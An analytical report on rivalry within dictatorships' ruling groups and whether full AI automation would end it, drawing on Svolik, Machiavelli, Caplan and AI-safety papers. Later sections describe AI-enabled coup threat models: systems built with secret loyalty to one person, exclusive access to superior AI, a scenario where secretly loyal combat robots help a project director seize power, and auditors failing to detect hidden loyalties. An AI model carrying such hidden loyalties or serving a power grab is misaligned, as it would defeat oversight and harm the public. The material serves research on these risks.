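# Elite Splits in Small Ruling Groups and Whether AI Would End Them

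## Rulers, co-rulers and the people who carry out orders

An elite split is an open break inside the small group that runs a dictatorship, over who should rule or how the members should share power. Political scientists study these splits closely because insiders have removed far more dictators than popular uprisings have. Every ruler so far has depended on soldiers, police, officials and workers, but artificial intelligence (AI) systems may come to do all of their work. A ruling group with such systems would have much less to fear from the population. It is harder to say whether its members would have less to fear from one another, because someone would still have to decide what the machines do.

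### Why no ruler has governed alone

David Hume argued in *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741) that a tyrant is only one person, whose "bodily force can reach but a small way", and that any further power depends on what other people believe. Hume called this belief "opinion" and divided it into opinion of interest and opinion of right. People may think that the government benefits them, or that no other they could easily get would do better, and they may also think that it has a right to rule. Hume applied the point even to military despotism. A sultan of Egypt might drive his defenceless subjects like cattle, but he still had to win over the mamluks, the slave soldiers who enforced his orders.

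In *The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude* (1576), the French writer Étienne de la Boétie described how a tyrant rules through a chain of people. Four or five favourites hold the country for him, some six hundred people profit under the favourites, and six thousand more profit under the six hundred. La Boétie also thought the favourites were the people most likely to kill the tyrant. They can see that no law or equal restrains him, he reasoned, so they cannot trust that their own wealth or lives will last. His Roman examples include the emperor Antoninus, better known as Caracalla, who died in a plot by Macrinus, the commander of his guard.

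A list of murdered emperors is weak evidence of how often insiders remove rulers, but modern data support the same conclusion. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik found that insiders removed more than two-thirds of the dictators who lost office by nonconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Svolik bases his theory of dictatorship on two problems that every dictator faces.

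One is the problem of authoritarian control, in which a few people have to hold down a majority that has no share in power. The danger that the majority will rise up, strike or refuse to cooperate is called the mass threat. It brought down Nicolae Ceaușescu of Romania in December 1989. Riots broke out in the town of Timișoara, and then a crowd of about 100,000 turned on Ceaușescu at a rally his government had called in Bucharest. Promises of higher salaries did not calm the crowd, so he ordered the security forces to disperse it. Protests spread across the country, and the army refused to go on using force. Within three days Ceaușescu was under arrest, and he was executed after a summary military trial. His fall depended on the soldiers as well as the crowd, because he could use force against the protesters while the soldiers obeyed him.

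The other is the problem of authoritarian power-sharing. A leader's allies may turn on him, as Leonid Brezhnev and other senior Soviet politicians turned on Nikita Khrushchev in 1964. Svolik traces the problem to two conditions: no independent authority can enforce agreements between the leader and the allies, and violence is always available as the last resort. This creates a commitment problem, in which a deal that would suit everyone fails because someone will later be able to gain by breaking it. Suppose a leader promises to consult the allies on appointments. Each post he fills without them adds to his own following, and no court will stop him. The allies can deter him only by threatening to remove him. Since they cannot be sure that an attempt would succeed, they may let a small breach pass, and after several breaches they may be too weak to act. Svolik calls a leader an established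 autocrat once he is so strong that his allies can no longer credibly threaten to remove him. Stalin after the purges of the 1930s is the standard case. Svolik expects such leaders to be rare but to appear in every kind of dictatorship.

The problem of control helps to create the problem of power-sharing. In Svolik's account, a leader takes on allies because he seldom has the resources to hold off the population alone. AI that could hold off the population for him would remove that reason, but the allies he already had would still be in place.

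### Leaders, regimes, coups and splits

The leader is the person who holds the top office or the most power in a dictatorship. Bashar al-Asad became Syria's leader in July 2000. He had trained as an eye doctor and came home from London only because his elder brother, the intended heir, had died in a car accident.

The ruling group consists of the few people who make the main decisions and whose support the leader needs. Asad inherited his from his father, who in his last years had persuaded long-standing allies, leading businessmen and officials of the ruling Baath Party to support the succession. An organisation chart is a poor guide to who belongs to such a group. Geddes, Wright and Frantz note in *How Dictatorships Work* that small elites usually decide things in informal settings, that legislatures often ratify choices made elsewhere, and that a cabinet minister may just carry out what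 others have decided.

A regime is the set of formal and informal rules that determine which group rulers come from and who chooses them. It can outlast a leader. *New Data Set* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz 2014) illustrates this with Egypt. Islamic extremists assassinated President Anwar Sadat in 1981, hoping to end the secular regime he led. Hosni Mubarak, another military officer and ruling-party official from Sadat's inner circle, quickly replaced him. The same group kept governing by the same basic rules, so the regime survived.

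Iran's 1979 revolution replaced one dictatorship with another, but it was a change of regime because rulers now came from an entirely different group. Under the monarchy, the shah had made the basic decisions with a small circle of advisers whom he picked himself. After the revolution, clerics and commanders of the Revolutionary Guard took over and arrested most of the shah's senior people who were still in the country. When Ali Khamenei later succeeded Ruhollah Khomeini as supreme leader, the basic rules stayed the same and only the leader changed.

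A coup is the forced removal of a leader by insiders, but scholars disagree about which insiders count. Svolik includes anyone inside the regime, so Khrushchev's fall was a coup by his definition. Geddes and colleagues count only removals by members of the regime's own military, which excludes Khrushchev's fall because his party colleagues ousted him. The broader definition suits a question about AI better, because people who fight over control of computer systems need not be officers. A coup may replace one general with another from the same command council and leave the regime in place, or it may remove the whole ruling group.

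An elite split can end without a coup. The leader may win and purge the challengers, the two sides may reach a new bargain, or they may go to war, as Alexander the Great's successors did after his death. In *The Prince*, written in 1513, Machiavelli asked why the Persian empire, which Alexander had only just conquered, did not rebel against these successors. He answered that the conquered population gave them no trouble and that the only disorders were those they provoked themselves out of ambition. The ruling group split even though it faced almost no mass threat. The weakness of this case as a precedent for AI is that each successor had an army of human soldiers who would follow him against the others.

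### Agents and co-rulers

Machiavelli explained the Persian case by comparing two monarchies of his own day, and the difference between them is central to the whole question. The Ottoman sultan governed through servants, whom he sent to the provinces and moved as he chose. They held office by his favour, and the people they governed felt no particular attachment to them. The king of France governed among barons who had lands and subjects of their own, and he could not take away the barons' privileges "except at his peril".

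The sultan's administrators were agents, people who carry out rulers' orders, as soldiers, police officers and officials do. The barons were co-rulers, members of the ruling group who had their own share of control, not just a job from the leader. An agent's power ends with the appointment, but a co-ruler who loses an office still has followers, money, weapons or a recognised right to be consulted, and can use them to resist. Machiavelli concluded that an invader could always get into France by winning over some discontented baron, but would gain little by bribing the sultan's ministers, because they could not bring the people with them.

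Machines could replace agents, the people who carry out a ruler's orders. If an AI system can guard a prison, audit a tax return or fly a drone, the ruler no longer needs the guard, the auditor or the pilot, and need not worry that they will refuse. Co-rulers, however, claim a say in which orders are given, and automating the work does not by itself end that claim.

In practice, one person is often both a co-ruler and an agent. A general carries out the leader's orders but also commands troops, and Geddes and colleagues explain how this gives generals a share of power. Where many officers command armed men, they can credibly threaten to oust a military dictator who fails to consult them, so he consults them. Geddes and colleagues add that the officers must also be able to promise support in return, which they can do only if their juniors obey. In a factionalised army the dictator has less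 reason to listen, because a deal with the generals will not prevent a coup by someone of lower rank.

People who carry out orders can also become co-rulers. Svolik argues that relying on soldiers for repression is dangerous because the resources that let them crush the opposition also let them act against the regime. Once a government cannot survive without its army, the army can demand a share of power as well as pay. In Uruguay in 1973, the military formalized its influence through a National Security Council that assisted a series of docile presidents. Zine El Abidine Ben Ali of Tunisia kept his army small and underequipped to prevent it from gaining this kind of power. If machines replaced soldiers, soldiers could no longer become co-rulers this way, because they would have no service to withhold.

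It is less clear what automation would do to a general who is already at the top, and much of the later argument depends on this. If the general's place in the ruling group rested on the obedience of soldiers, automating the soldiers would remove that source of power, even if the general kept the title and the seat on the council. Svolik finds that committees and ruling councils fail to constrain a leader when no credible threat of force backs them, which is a reason to take this possibility seriously. But by then the general might have another source of power, such as the authority to approve what the military systems do. If the systems act only when several people agree, control of them is divided, and a co-ruler could veto their use without commanding any soldiers, provided that nobody could get round the veto.

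*Extreme power concentration*, an article by 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice on pressing global problems, includes an invented scenario in which the proviso fails. The US government puts its AI projects under a nine-seat council. A company called Apex holds three of the seats and also supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. By 2035, executives of Apex and another company control what information reaches the other members and could seize the council outright, though they have no need to. The other members keep their seats and votes but have become something close to agents. The scenario illustrates how people can have a formal share in decisions without actual control over the systems, but it is not evidence that this is likely to happen.

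### Full automation and three views

From here on, this report assumes full automation, meaning that AI systems can do everything rulers now need agents and workers to do. The purpose is to examine rivalry among rulers separately from their dependence on other people, not to make a forecast. In a real split, one faction may have the army and another the capital's police, and a strike may weaken the first. Nobody can say afterwards how much of the outcome came from the rivalry and how much from the people the rulers depended on.

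The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million. 80,000 Hours points out that whoever runs an undertaking of that size has to persuade a great many people that it is at least acceptable, and that an AI workforce would remove that need. Forecasts differ on when this might happen. In an older survey that the 80,000 Hours article cites, leading AI researchers gave even odds of AI being able to do all human tasks by 2047, but of its automating all human occupations only by 2116. The two questions are nearly the same, yet the answers differ by almost seventy years. Several heads of AI companies expected human-level systems within a few years.

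Assuming full automation also means assuming that the machines do as they are told, which some writers reject. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure over the longer term. A ruler can jail a disloyal official but cannot meaningfully put software on trial, and software has none of the fears and attachments that keep human servants in line, so "machine loyalty" is not loyalty in the human sense. If that is right, the AI systems become a further danger to every member of the ruling group at once. This is a serious objection, but it concerns whether anyone can control the systems, while the question here is who does, if anyone can. The assumption of full automation replaces human agents with obedient machines but does not specify whom the machines obey.

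There are three views of how automation would affect rivalry among co-rulers. The first is that rivalry would survive, because co-rulers would still want different things and have no authority above them to enforce a bargain, and they would now also fight over who directs the machines. The second is that AI would end splits at the top, because a leader whom the AI systems obey would need no allies and nobody could remove him. Much of the reasoning for this view comes from a report on AI-enabled coups by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar. The third is that rivalry would become winner-take-all, with a small advantage bringing total control and the losers keeping nothing.

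*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives one reason why small advantages might grow in this way. Under ordinary exponential growth, a party that is a year ahead of its rival stays ahead by the same ratio. If growth is super-exponential, meaning that the growth rate keeps rising, the ratio widens every year even though both parties follow the same curve. The argument is about countries and companies, which have their own economies or businesses to grow. Members of a single ruling group may all be using the same AI systems, in which case one member could get ahead only by other means, such as having privileged access to those systems or being able to lock the others out.

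## The view that rivalry among rulers survives automation

The argument that rivalry would outlast automation has four premises: no outside authority can enforce a deal among rulers, rulers can always resort to violence if they fall out, control of the state is worth fighting for, and more than one person is able to fight for it. Obedient machines would not undermine the first three. The fourth is weaker, because rulers have always fought one another through human followers, and automation would take those followers away.

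### What automation would leave in place

In *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics*, Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik (2016) treat independent courts that can hold rulers to their promises as an essential difference between democracy and dictatorship. Automating a dictatorship's courts would not make them independent. An AI judge that obeys the leader is no more independent than a human judge who does, and one that obeys the whole ruling group could not settle a dispute that split the group. The exception would be a system that no member could re-instruct after the rulers made a deal, which would give them an outside authority if someone could build it.

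Rulers could still use violence against each other, though with different weapons. About a third of leadership changes in dictatorships between 1946 and 2008 involved overt violence, according to a count by Svolik cited by Gehlbach and colleagues. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* says that automated armies could make coups more likely. It also points out that most attacks can only disable an enemy's weapons, while a cyber-attack can give the attacker control of them. The paper is discussing enemies in general, but the danger could be greater inside a ruling group, because a co-ruler may already have some access to the systems and know who else does.

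Control of an automated state would also be worth more than control of any state today, since whoever directed the systems would direct the army, the administration and the economy at once. One objection is that so much wealth would leave the rulers with nothing to fight about. This fits some theories of dictatorship, which treat loyalty mainly as a matter of payment. McGovern's doctoral dissertation, *Dictators Who Dominate* (2016), describes one in which supporters back whoever can credibly promise them the most. The incumbent can match any rival's offer and has a record of paying, so in equilibrium he stays in office forever. Such theories add complications to explain why real leaders fall. For instance, revenue may drop, and supporters may mistake their smaller payments for theft. An automated economy might pay everyone at the top so well that this seldom happened.

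McGovern draws on Svolik's work to argue that allies lose a year's payment when a leader withholds money, but when he takes away their power they also lose the means of enforcing every later payment. Co-rulers whom AI had made immensely rich would still depend on the goodwill of whoever controlled it, which would give them a reason to want control for themselves. La Boétie thought that favourites killed their tyrants out of much the same fear.

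### Grabs and rebellions

Svolik's article *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* (2009) models this commitment problem as a game between a dictator and a ruling coalition, who start with some division of power. The dictator may take more than his share, for example by giving a regiment to one of his own followers or moving a budget out of an ally's ministry, and the coalition may respond with a coup.

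The allies cannot see clearly what the dictator is doing. If he dismisses a minister, the minister may have been stealing or may have been obstructing him. The allies have to decide whether to rebel based on such signs.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows why small grabs can succeed. Suppose a successful rebellion is worth 10 to the allies, a failed one is worth 0, and staying quiet is worth 4. If a rebellion succeeds with probability *p*, its expected value is 10*p*, so rebelling is better than staying quiet only when *p* is above 0.4. Let *p* start at 0.6 and fall by 0.05 with each unpunished grab. After the fifth grab, *p* is 0.35, and the allies will not rebel even if they now know exactly what the dictator has done. If he had tried to take as much in one step, they would probably have noticed in time to rebel with a better chance of success. Staying quiet would also lose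 value as the dictator took more, so the allies would accept a lower chance of success, but he still becomes safe if *p* falls faster than the minimum they would accept.

The result depends on both the hidden grabs and the lack of enforceable promises. If the allies saw everything, they could rebel after the first grab, while a rebellion was still likely to succeed, and a dictator who knew this would have good reason not to try. If he could bind himself to the original division, they would not need to watch him. Secrecy cannot explain every case, since some grabs, such as the creation of a new palace guard, are hard to miss. Allies may also see the danger but each wait for someone else to take the risk.

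The game has two possible outcomes. Under contested rule, the allies can still remove the leader, which restrains him but leaves him insecure. McGovern writes that the leader lasts until his allies come to believe, rightly or wrongly, that he is incompetent or untrustworthy. In the other outcome, the leader becomes an established autocrat and can break his promises with little to fear.

Stalin is the main example in *And Then There Was One!* (2012), the chapter of Svolik's book on how leaders become personal dictators. He was at first less well known than other revolutionaries, and he removed his rivals gradually, starting with Trotsky and the left wing of the Communist Party, then Bukharin and the right wing, then many of the old revolutionaries. Bukharin had sided with Stalin against Trotsky, and had fewer potential allies left when he needed them himself.

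### What leaders' time in office shows

If the theory is right, leaders should face less danger from their allies the longer they stay in office. Most leaders start out contested, and a few become established. Contested leaders keep losing power, so established ones make up a growing share of those who remain. Svolik tests the theory on leaders' tenure and offers it as an explanation for why tenure varies so much.

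In Svolik's data for 1946 to 2008, as McGovern reports them, dictators lasted from several days to nearly fifty years. The median was three and a half years and the mean 7.2, and only about 10 percent reached twenty years. Excluding leaders who fell within their first year, the median was six years. One would expect many short reigns and a few very long ones if rivals keep challenging most leaders and a few leaders escape this.

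The same pattern could arise without any power grabs. Suppose that some leaders are abler than others from the start, or have more oil to sell. The weaker leaders would fall early, so the risk of removal would decline with time in office even though no individual leader had become safer. McGovern's own study tests the mechanism more directly. She uses cabinet turnover between 1990 and 2014 to separate leaders who purged heavily from those who purged little. She argues that a purge angers allies and makes a coup more likely in the short run, but that leaders who survive this period face weaker and less connected opponents. This evidence is also ambiguous, because a leader who is already secure can purge more freely, and the purges would then be a result of his security.

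### When one person has won

The best argument against the view that rivalry survives also comes from Svolik's model, which predicts that rivalry will stop once one person has won. Stalin ruled until he died in 1953. Fidel Castro held power for about fifty years and gave it up because of illness. Saddam Hussein purged the leadership of Iraq's ruling party in 1979 and fell only when the United States invaded in 2003. In all three countries, no court could enforce a bargain, violence was readily available and control was worth having, yet the leaders' associates could not remove them. Anyone who holds that rivalry survives has to accept that it lasts only while someone other than the leader can fight.

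Defenders of the view can answer that few leaders get that far. Only one dictator in ten lasts twenty years, and some of those do it by sharing power. In *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, a survey of research by economists and political scientists, Egorov and Sonin (2026) write that "no dictator rules alone". They also report Newson and Trebbi's argument that the normal condition in many such regimes is a balance among factions that cannot defeat one another.

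When one ruler does defeat his rivals, his dominance also tends to end with him. Svolik quotes the historian Oleg Khlevniuk, who divides supreme power in Soviet history into oligarchy and dictatorship, and finds dictatorship only under Stalin. After Stalin died, the other members of the Politburo, the party's top committee, eliminated Stalin's security chief, Lavrentiy Beria, arguably the most powerful of them.

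A model by Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, which Gehlbach and colleagues explain with a worked example, shows why Beria might have been safe under Stalin and doomed without him. In the model, any members of a ruling group who together have more power than the rest combined can eliminate them, but the survivors cannot promise to stop there. A group of two is therefore unstable unless the members are exactly equal, because the stronger eliminates the weaker. Three members with power 3, 4 and 5 are safe, since any two who removed the third would be left as an unstable pair, and the weaker of the two can foresee this. If a fourth member with power 10 joins them, the other three eliminate him even though he is the strongest, because their combined power is 12.

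The example then adds a fifth member with power 20, who stands for Stalin. The other four outweigh him by 22 to 20, but they need the member with power 10, who will not help because the remaining three would then turn on him. Stalin also needs partners to purge anyone, but any who joined him would be at his mercy afterwards. All five therefore stay, held together without a court or constitution by each member's fear of what would follow the next purge. Once Stalin dies, the three smaller members are free to remove the man with power 10.

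### Whether anyone else could still fight

All this evidence comes from societies in which many people hold the means of violence. McGovern writes that a dictator has an "indirect monopoly of coercive power", because he controls the people who control the weapons. The economist Mancur Olson instead modelled the ruler as a "stationary bandit" who holds the monopoly himself. McGovern finds this simplistic, but full automation could make it accurate. In that case, the figure of one in ten would be a poor guide to the future, because it reflects how hard it has been to dominate allies who had human followers.

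Mutual fear protects a ruling group only while no member has more power than all the others combined. In the coalition model, if the strongest of the four members had power 13 instead of 10, he would outweigh the other three together and could eliminate them all without a partner.

Seizing an ally's power might also work better when that power rests on machines rather than people. McGovern complains that Svolik leaves "power" vague and writes as if a dictator could transfer an ally's power to himself. She thinks a purge mostly destroys it. When Vladimir Putin's government arrested the oil magnate Mikhail Khodorkovsky in 2003, it seized and sold his assets and jailed him in a remote camp, where he could not easily organise anyone. In other cases, a victim's followers may survive the purge and join a challenger. AI systems could make something close to Svolik's transfer possible. A leader who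 cancelled a co-ruler's authority over a fleet of drones could take over the whole fleet, and the drones would have no loyalty to their former commander.

The leader would also have little reason to recruit able newcomers. In *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present*, Gehlbach previews a model in which a ruler decides whether to recruit a right-hand man who may later try to seize power. A competent deputy helps the ruler get more out of the country but is costly to keep loyal. Kemal Atatürk was able to keep the gifted İsmet İnönü as his deputy, while Idi Amin of Uganda had no regular deputy and often served as his own defence minister. The model also implies that rulers share less power when holding power is more valuable, because a deputy has more to gain by taking over. Automation would push rulers towards Amin's arrangement by doing the deputy's work and by raising the value of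 the ruler's position. Gehlbach offers historical illustrations but no statistical test, and the model covers new recruits, not existing co-rulers.

Automation would make a coup harder for those co-rulers in one way and easier in another. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that automating the security forces would weaken their ability to overthrow a government or to stand aside while others do it. A plotter inside the ruling group would lose these potential helpers but might not need them. A traditional coup takes many conspirators, but a small group with highly advanced AI could carry one out, according to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), which discusses threats to elected governments from inside AI companies. Needing fewer people would also help a co-ruler overthrow a dictator, provided the co-ruler could get the AI systems to obey.

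Applying Svolik's argument about dictators to rulers with AI is an inference, and recent writing on AI makes only parts of the argument. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) comes closest. It discusses the idea that the first state to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, could dominate all the others, but it doubts that such a state could keep its own politics stable. Whoever controlled the system could overturn any existing political or military authority in what it calls a "snap coup". Such a coup would split the elite, but the rivalry would last only if somebody could later overthrow the winner in the same way.

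On Svolik's reasoning, much would depend on who controlled the automated systems when they were introduced. If several members of the ruling group each controlled systems that the others could not switch off, the leader would begin under contested rule and would have to win dominance through a series of power grabs, as Stalin did. If the leader alone controlled the systems, he would begin as an established autocrat.

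## The view that AI would end splits at the top

There are two arguments that AI would end splits among rulers. One is that a single ruler would no longer need partners and could discard or ignore them. The other is that several rulers would stay in place and have AI hold them to a bargain. Both appear in Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a paper from the research organisation Forethought. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which they define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They argue that AGI would make it feasible for an institution to pursue fixed goals for millions of years, but they don't claim that this is likely.

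### A ruler who needs no partners

The paper reviews how governments have lost power in the past, and section 3.4 covers coups and revolutions. In some, people whose support the state needs, such as soldiers or the security forces, start the rebellion or allow it when they could have stopped it. In others, the rebels win even though the state's supporters oppose them throughout.

Finnveden and colleagues argue that rebellions by essential supporters would disappear if aligned AI systems replaced those supporters. By "aligned" they mean that the systems competently pursue the regime's goal and fail only by accident. Rebellions by everyone else would become implausible once the regime was far stronger than its population, and people could not hurt such a regime by refusing to work. They estimate that even assigning one AI system to watch each person would take only a small part of an automated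 economy's capacity, and they suspect that much less would be enough.

This covers most of the ways insiders have brought down leaders. A minister who wants the leader gone needs troops to move, or at least to stay in barracks when the leader calls them, and machines that serve the leader would do neither. But the argument is about an institution and its goal, and an institution can have several leaders. If a council of five rules and the machines obey the council, nobody has to fear a mutiny, but the council may still divide three against two. The argument rules out splits at the top only if the machines' goal is to obey one person.

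*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), the Forethought report behind much of this view, describes three mechanisms by which one person could gain that kind of control. One is AI that is openly loyal to a leader. Human staff can withdraw their loyalty, but developers could build an AI workforce to obey a single person. The report predicts pressure for AI systems that follow the law instead, but a leader's existing authority makes a demand for obedience look normal. In one of the report's invented examples, an army facing a rival power hurries to replace its soldiers with robots, and the head of state insists that the robots obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first, so in some situations the robots will carry out his illegal orders.

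Another mechanism is secret loyalty, where a system appears to serve the institution that uses it but advances one person's interests. The last is exclusive access, where a few people may have AI that is far better at strategy, persuasion, weapons design or hacking than anyone else's. Davidson and colleagues reason that people could keep one another in check if everyone had such systems.

They add that a coup leader who began with human supporters could later replace all of them with AI, "including their closest allies". La Boétie's tyrant needed his favourites because each brought hundreds of other people with him. A ruler with a loyal AI workforce would not need allies for that reason.

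Secret loyalty and exclusive access help the leader less reliably, because they help whoever has them. In the report's longest scenario, the US government puts its most advanced AI development under one project director, who makes the resulting systems secretly loyal to himself. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, the director has combat robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state. This is an elite split that the leader loses. The mechanisms could end splits once someone has won, but before that they also give insiders new ways to start one.

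### Khrushchev's fall with an automated security service

The strongest support for the first route is that insiders who removed leaders in the past relied on human agents to do it. Khrushchev's fall in 1964 is a useful test because it involved no fighting, so his rivals might seem to have hardly needed agents.

By the usual account, Khrushchev was on holiday by the Black Sea in October when his colleagues called him back to Moscow for a meeting of the Presidium, the party's top committee. They attacked his record and pressed him to retire, and the larger Central Committee approved his retirement. The plotters included the head of the KGB, the security service that supplied Khrushchev's bodyguards.

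The KGB helped the plotters mainly by not exposing them while they were sounding out colleagues and not arresting them when they confronted Khrushchev. An automated security service that obeyed Khrushchev personally would have told him whatever it learned of the plot, and he could have ordered it to detain the Presidium. His rivals would still have had their majorities in both committees, but no one to enforce the result against him.

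If the machines had instead taken their orders from the head of the KGB, the plotters would have been safer than they were in reality, because no junior officer could have warned Khrushchev or refused to act against him. If the machines had obeyed whoever held the office of party leader, Khrushchev could have used them until the vote, and Brezhnev could have used them afterwards. A leader who hesitated would have lost both his office and the machines when the vote went against him.

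Automation would have removed the choice that KGB officers had in 1964. That would have helped the leader if he controlled the machines, but automation would not have ensured that he did.

### Whether one person would already have control

The first route assumes that one person controls the systems from the start, but few dictators begin with anything close to that much control. The economist Bryan Caplan writes in his lecture notes on dictatorship that very few regimes fit a model in which one person decides everything. Stalin's Soviet Union, North Korea under the Kims and Germany in Hitler's last years come close. Elsewhere, other people have a say in practice, and a dictator who ignores them risks a coup. So in most dictatorships, several people would take part in buying, designing and commanding the AI systems, and some of them would understand what they stood to lose.

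*AGI and Lock-in* largely leaves out how one member of a ruling group would gain control over the others. Its argument about resisting opponents starts from a "dominant institution" that already has uncontested military and economic power and can make as many loyal AI systems as it likes. That is a fair starting point for asking how long such a regime could last.

A leader might manage it the way Svolik describes ordinary power grabs, through a series of contracts and appointments that each look too small to fight over. War or an emergency would help, because it would give him a reason to hurry and his colleagues a reason not to object. He would not need to automate the whole army. Davidson and colleagues point out that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening, though this helps his rivals as much as it helps him.

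The struggle for control could also make it harder to build obedient machines. Finnveden and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows how to guarantee alignment. They are optimistic partly because a dominant institution could use slow, expensive methods and forbid everyone else from deploying faster, less reliable systems. A leader still competing with co-rulers may not have that time. If he deploys systems that only seem aligned, he may remove his co-rulers and then lose power to the machines.

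Even a ruler who had won might not be entirely safe. The same paper gives cybersecurity as the main uncertainty about how much a dominant institution would have to control, since some hacks might do worldwide damage only where power is highly centralised. A former co-ruler who had helped to set up the systems would be a more dangerous attacker than a stranger. Whether anyone could still mount such an attack would depend on how much the ruler's AI had improved since then.

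### When the ruler dies

If everything depends on machines that obey one person, that person's death reopens the question of who rules. Caplan argues in *The totalitarian threat*, a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), that succession was the great weakness of totalitarian regimes. These are dictatorships that try to remake human behaviour through an all-embracing ideology, terror and control of the economy.

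Hitler's regime fell to foreign armies, but Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their power was very secure even while millions starved. Their regimes changed under their successors. Khrushchev kept the basic structure of Stalin's state but killed far fewer people and released most of the slave labourers. The colleagues who removed him stopped public discussion of the party's past "mistakes" without bringing back mass murder. As the leadership aged, it became hard to find a reliable veteran of Stalin's time, and in 1985 the party appointed the 54-year-old Mikhail Gorbachev, whose reforms ran out of control. In China, Deng Xiaoping won a short power struggle after Mao's death in 1976 and moved the country towards markets. Caplan thinks both systems could have gone on as before, but the new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth to maintain them.

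Caplan attributes the leaders' change of heart to contact with richer and freer countries, which senior officials were especially likely to see for themselves. A regime could protect its future leaders from such influences by cutting itself off, but it would then fall behind its rivals. A world government would not face this choice, so Caplan regards one as the main political danger. He thinks better surveillance of the public would do little to keep a regime in power, because the threat came from hidden sceptics within the party. Brain scans that exposed those sceptics would matter more, as would life extension. He finds it reasonable to believe that Stalin and Mao would still be in power if they could have stayed in peak condition. He gives a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and last for a thousand more.

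Caplan's argument concerns what Stalin's and Mao's successors did with the regimes they inherited, so statistics on whether regimes survive the year after a leader's death don't contradict it. In *When Dictators Die* (2016), the political scientists Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz studied all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012. The regime survived through the following year in 87 percent of cases, compared with 43 percent after other kinds of exit, according to a university summary, *When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016). Soviet communism outlived Stalin and Chinese communism outlived Mao, so both deaths fit this pattern.

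Finnveden and colleagues reply that succession need not remain a problem. Medicine, perhaps sped up by AGI, might end human ageing. AI systems do not age, and copies stored in many places would survive accidents and assassinations.

They also cite an estimate that seems to show that ageing matters little. The Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg described it on the 80,000 Hours podcast, in an episode by Wiblin and Harris (2018), *Oxford's Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war*. Sandberg used data on political leaders to model how age changes their risk of losing power. When he removed the effect of age, the average dictator stayed in office only four years longer. His starting average was about 12 years, well above the mean of 7.2 in Svolik's data, so the two were probably counting different leaders. Sandberg said the gain was small because few dictators die at home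 in bed and most fall to the "other scary people" around them. Caplan had said on the same podcast that an ageless Stalin would have an 80 percent chance of still ruling Russia, and Sandberg disagreed.

The estimate is less reassuring if AI also protects a dictator from those people. Suppose, for simplicity, that the risk of losing power is the same every year. An average rule of 12 years then means a yearly risk of 1/12. If ending ageing raises the average to 16 years, all the other causes together account for a yearly risk of 1/16, and ageing accounts for the remaining 1/48. If the other causes were removed but ageing remained, the average would be 48 years. If both were removed, nothing would end the rule. The figure of 48 is too high to take literally, because the risk of death rises steeply with age and many dictators come to power in middle age. But ageing adds little risk today because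 colleagues usually act first, so Sandberg's four extra years cannot be applied to an automated dictatorship.

An average can also hide the leaders who matter most. A contributor to the online discussion *Against immortality* found Sandberg's result only somewhat comforting, arguing that if even 2 percent of dictators could keep firm control for a thousand years or more, past data would probably be too limited to show it. Some evidence suggests that long-serving dictators are different. A researcher interviewed in Meduza's *A very grim portrait* (2023) said that for personalist leaders, who hold power largely in their own hands, death becomes the main way out of office after about twenty years.

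A ruler who still aged could make an ageless AI his heir. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz note in Good Authority that most autocrats avoid naming a successor, for fear that the heir will build up a following and remove them early. An aligned AI that carried on the ruler's goals would be an heir with no ambitions of its own. If it took no new orders after his death, the surviving members of the ruling group would have nothing to gain by fighting over it. But if it was designed to obey a human heir, they could fight over who that would be, much as Stalin's colleagues did in 1953.

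### Rulers who bind themselves

An AI system that kept to a dead ruler's goals could also keep to a deal among living rulers. This second route doesn't need a single winner. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests in section 2.2 that people or institutions with serious disagreements could jointly design AI systems that embody a compromise, then give those systems enough power, including military power, to enforce it. The paper says this could be "a solution to commitment problems", but it calls the idea speculative and raises it mainly in connection with cooperation between nations.

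If a ruling group adopted this idea, AI would serve as the outside authority that dictatorships lack. In the earlier example of the leader who promises to consult his allies on appointments, a jointly designed system that ran the administration could block any appointee the allies had not discussed. The allies would not have to watch for breaches themselves or need an army to deter them. The leader would benefit too, because allies who felt safe would have less reason to strike first.

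Ordinary constitutions also set out such promises, but people have to interpret and enforce them. Finnveden and colleagues describe how AI might do both over long periods. Before taking over, the system could discuss many difficult cases with the people who made the deal, so that it understood what they meant as well as what they wrote. If something unforeseen came up, the institution could start fresh copies of the original system, brief them in different ways and let them debate the answer. It could also regularly reset systems to a tested state and have several of them vote, so that one whose goals had drifted would be outvoted.

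The rulers would not have to settle everything at once. They could begin with an arrangement meant to last a few decades, extend it as they became surer of what they wanted, and leave some matters open to change by an agreed procedure. The paper gives one selfish motive for starting early. AGI might speed up technology and politics so much that, without such an arrangement, human rulers could not expect to keep power, or even stay safe, for the rest of their natural lives.

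All this depends on whether the partners can trust the system's design. If one of them has secretly made it loyal to him, the others will hand over their armed forces to a machine that serves him, and he will be the most eager to sign. *AGI and Lock-in* proposes testing systems in simulated crises and examining their internal workings. It assumes that the testers are usually at least as capable as the system. Davidson and colleagues, who include Finnveden from the earlier paper, are more worried. Auditors might miss a secret loyalty because their AI is weaker than the developer's, or because the developer does not give them enough access to the model and its training data.

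Together, the two papers suggest that AI could enforce a deal among rulers who can each check the system with capable AI of their own. It would be far less useful to a group in which one member runs the AI project and the others have to trust what he says about it. Technical methods of sharing control might help, but the weaker members would still need a way to confirm that those methods worked. Rulers with equal access to AI could also best restrain one another without such a system, so the second route works best where the danger of one member taking over is smallest.

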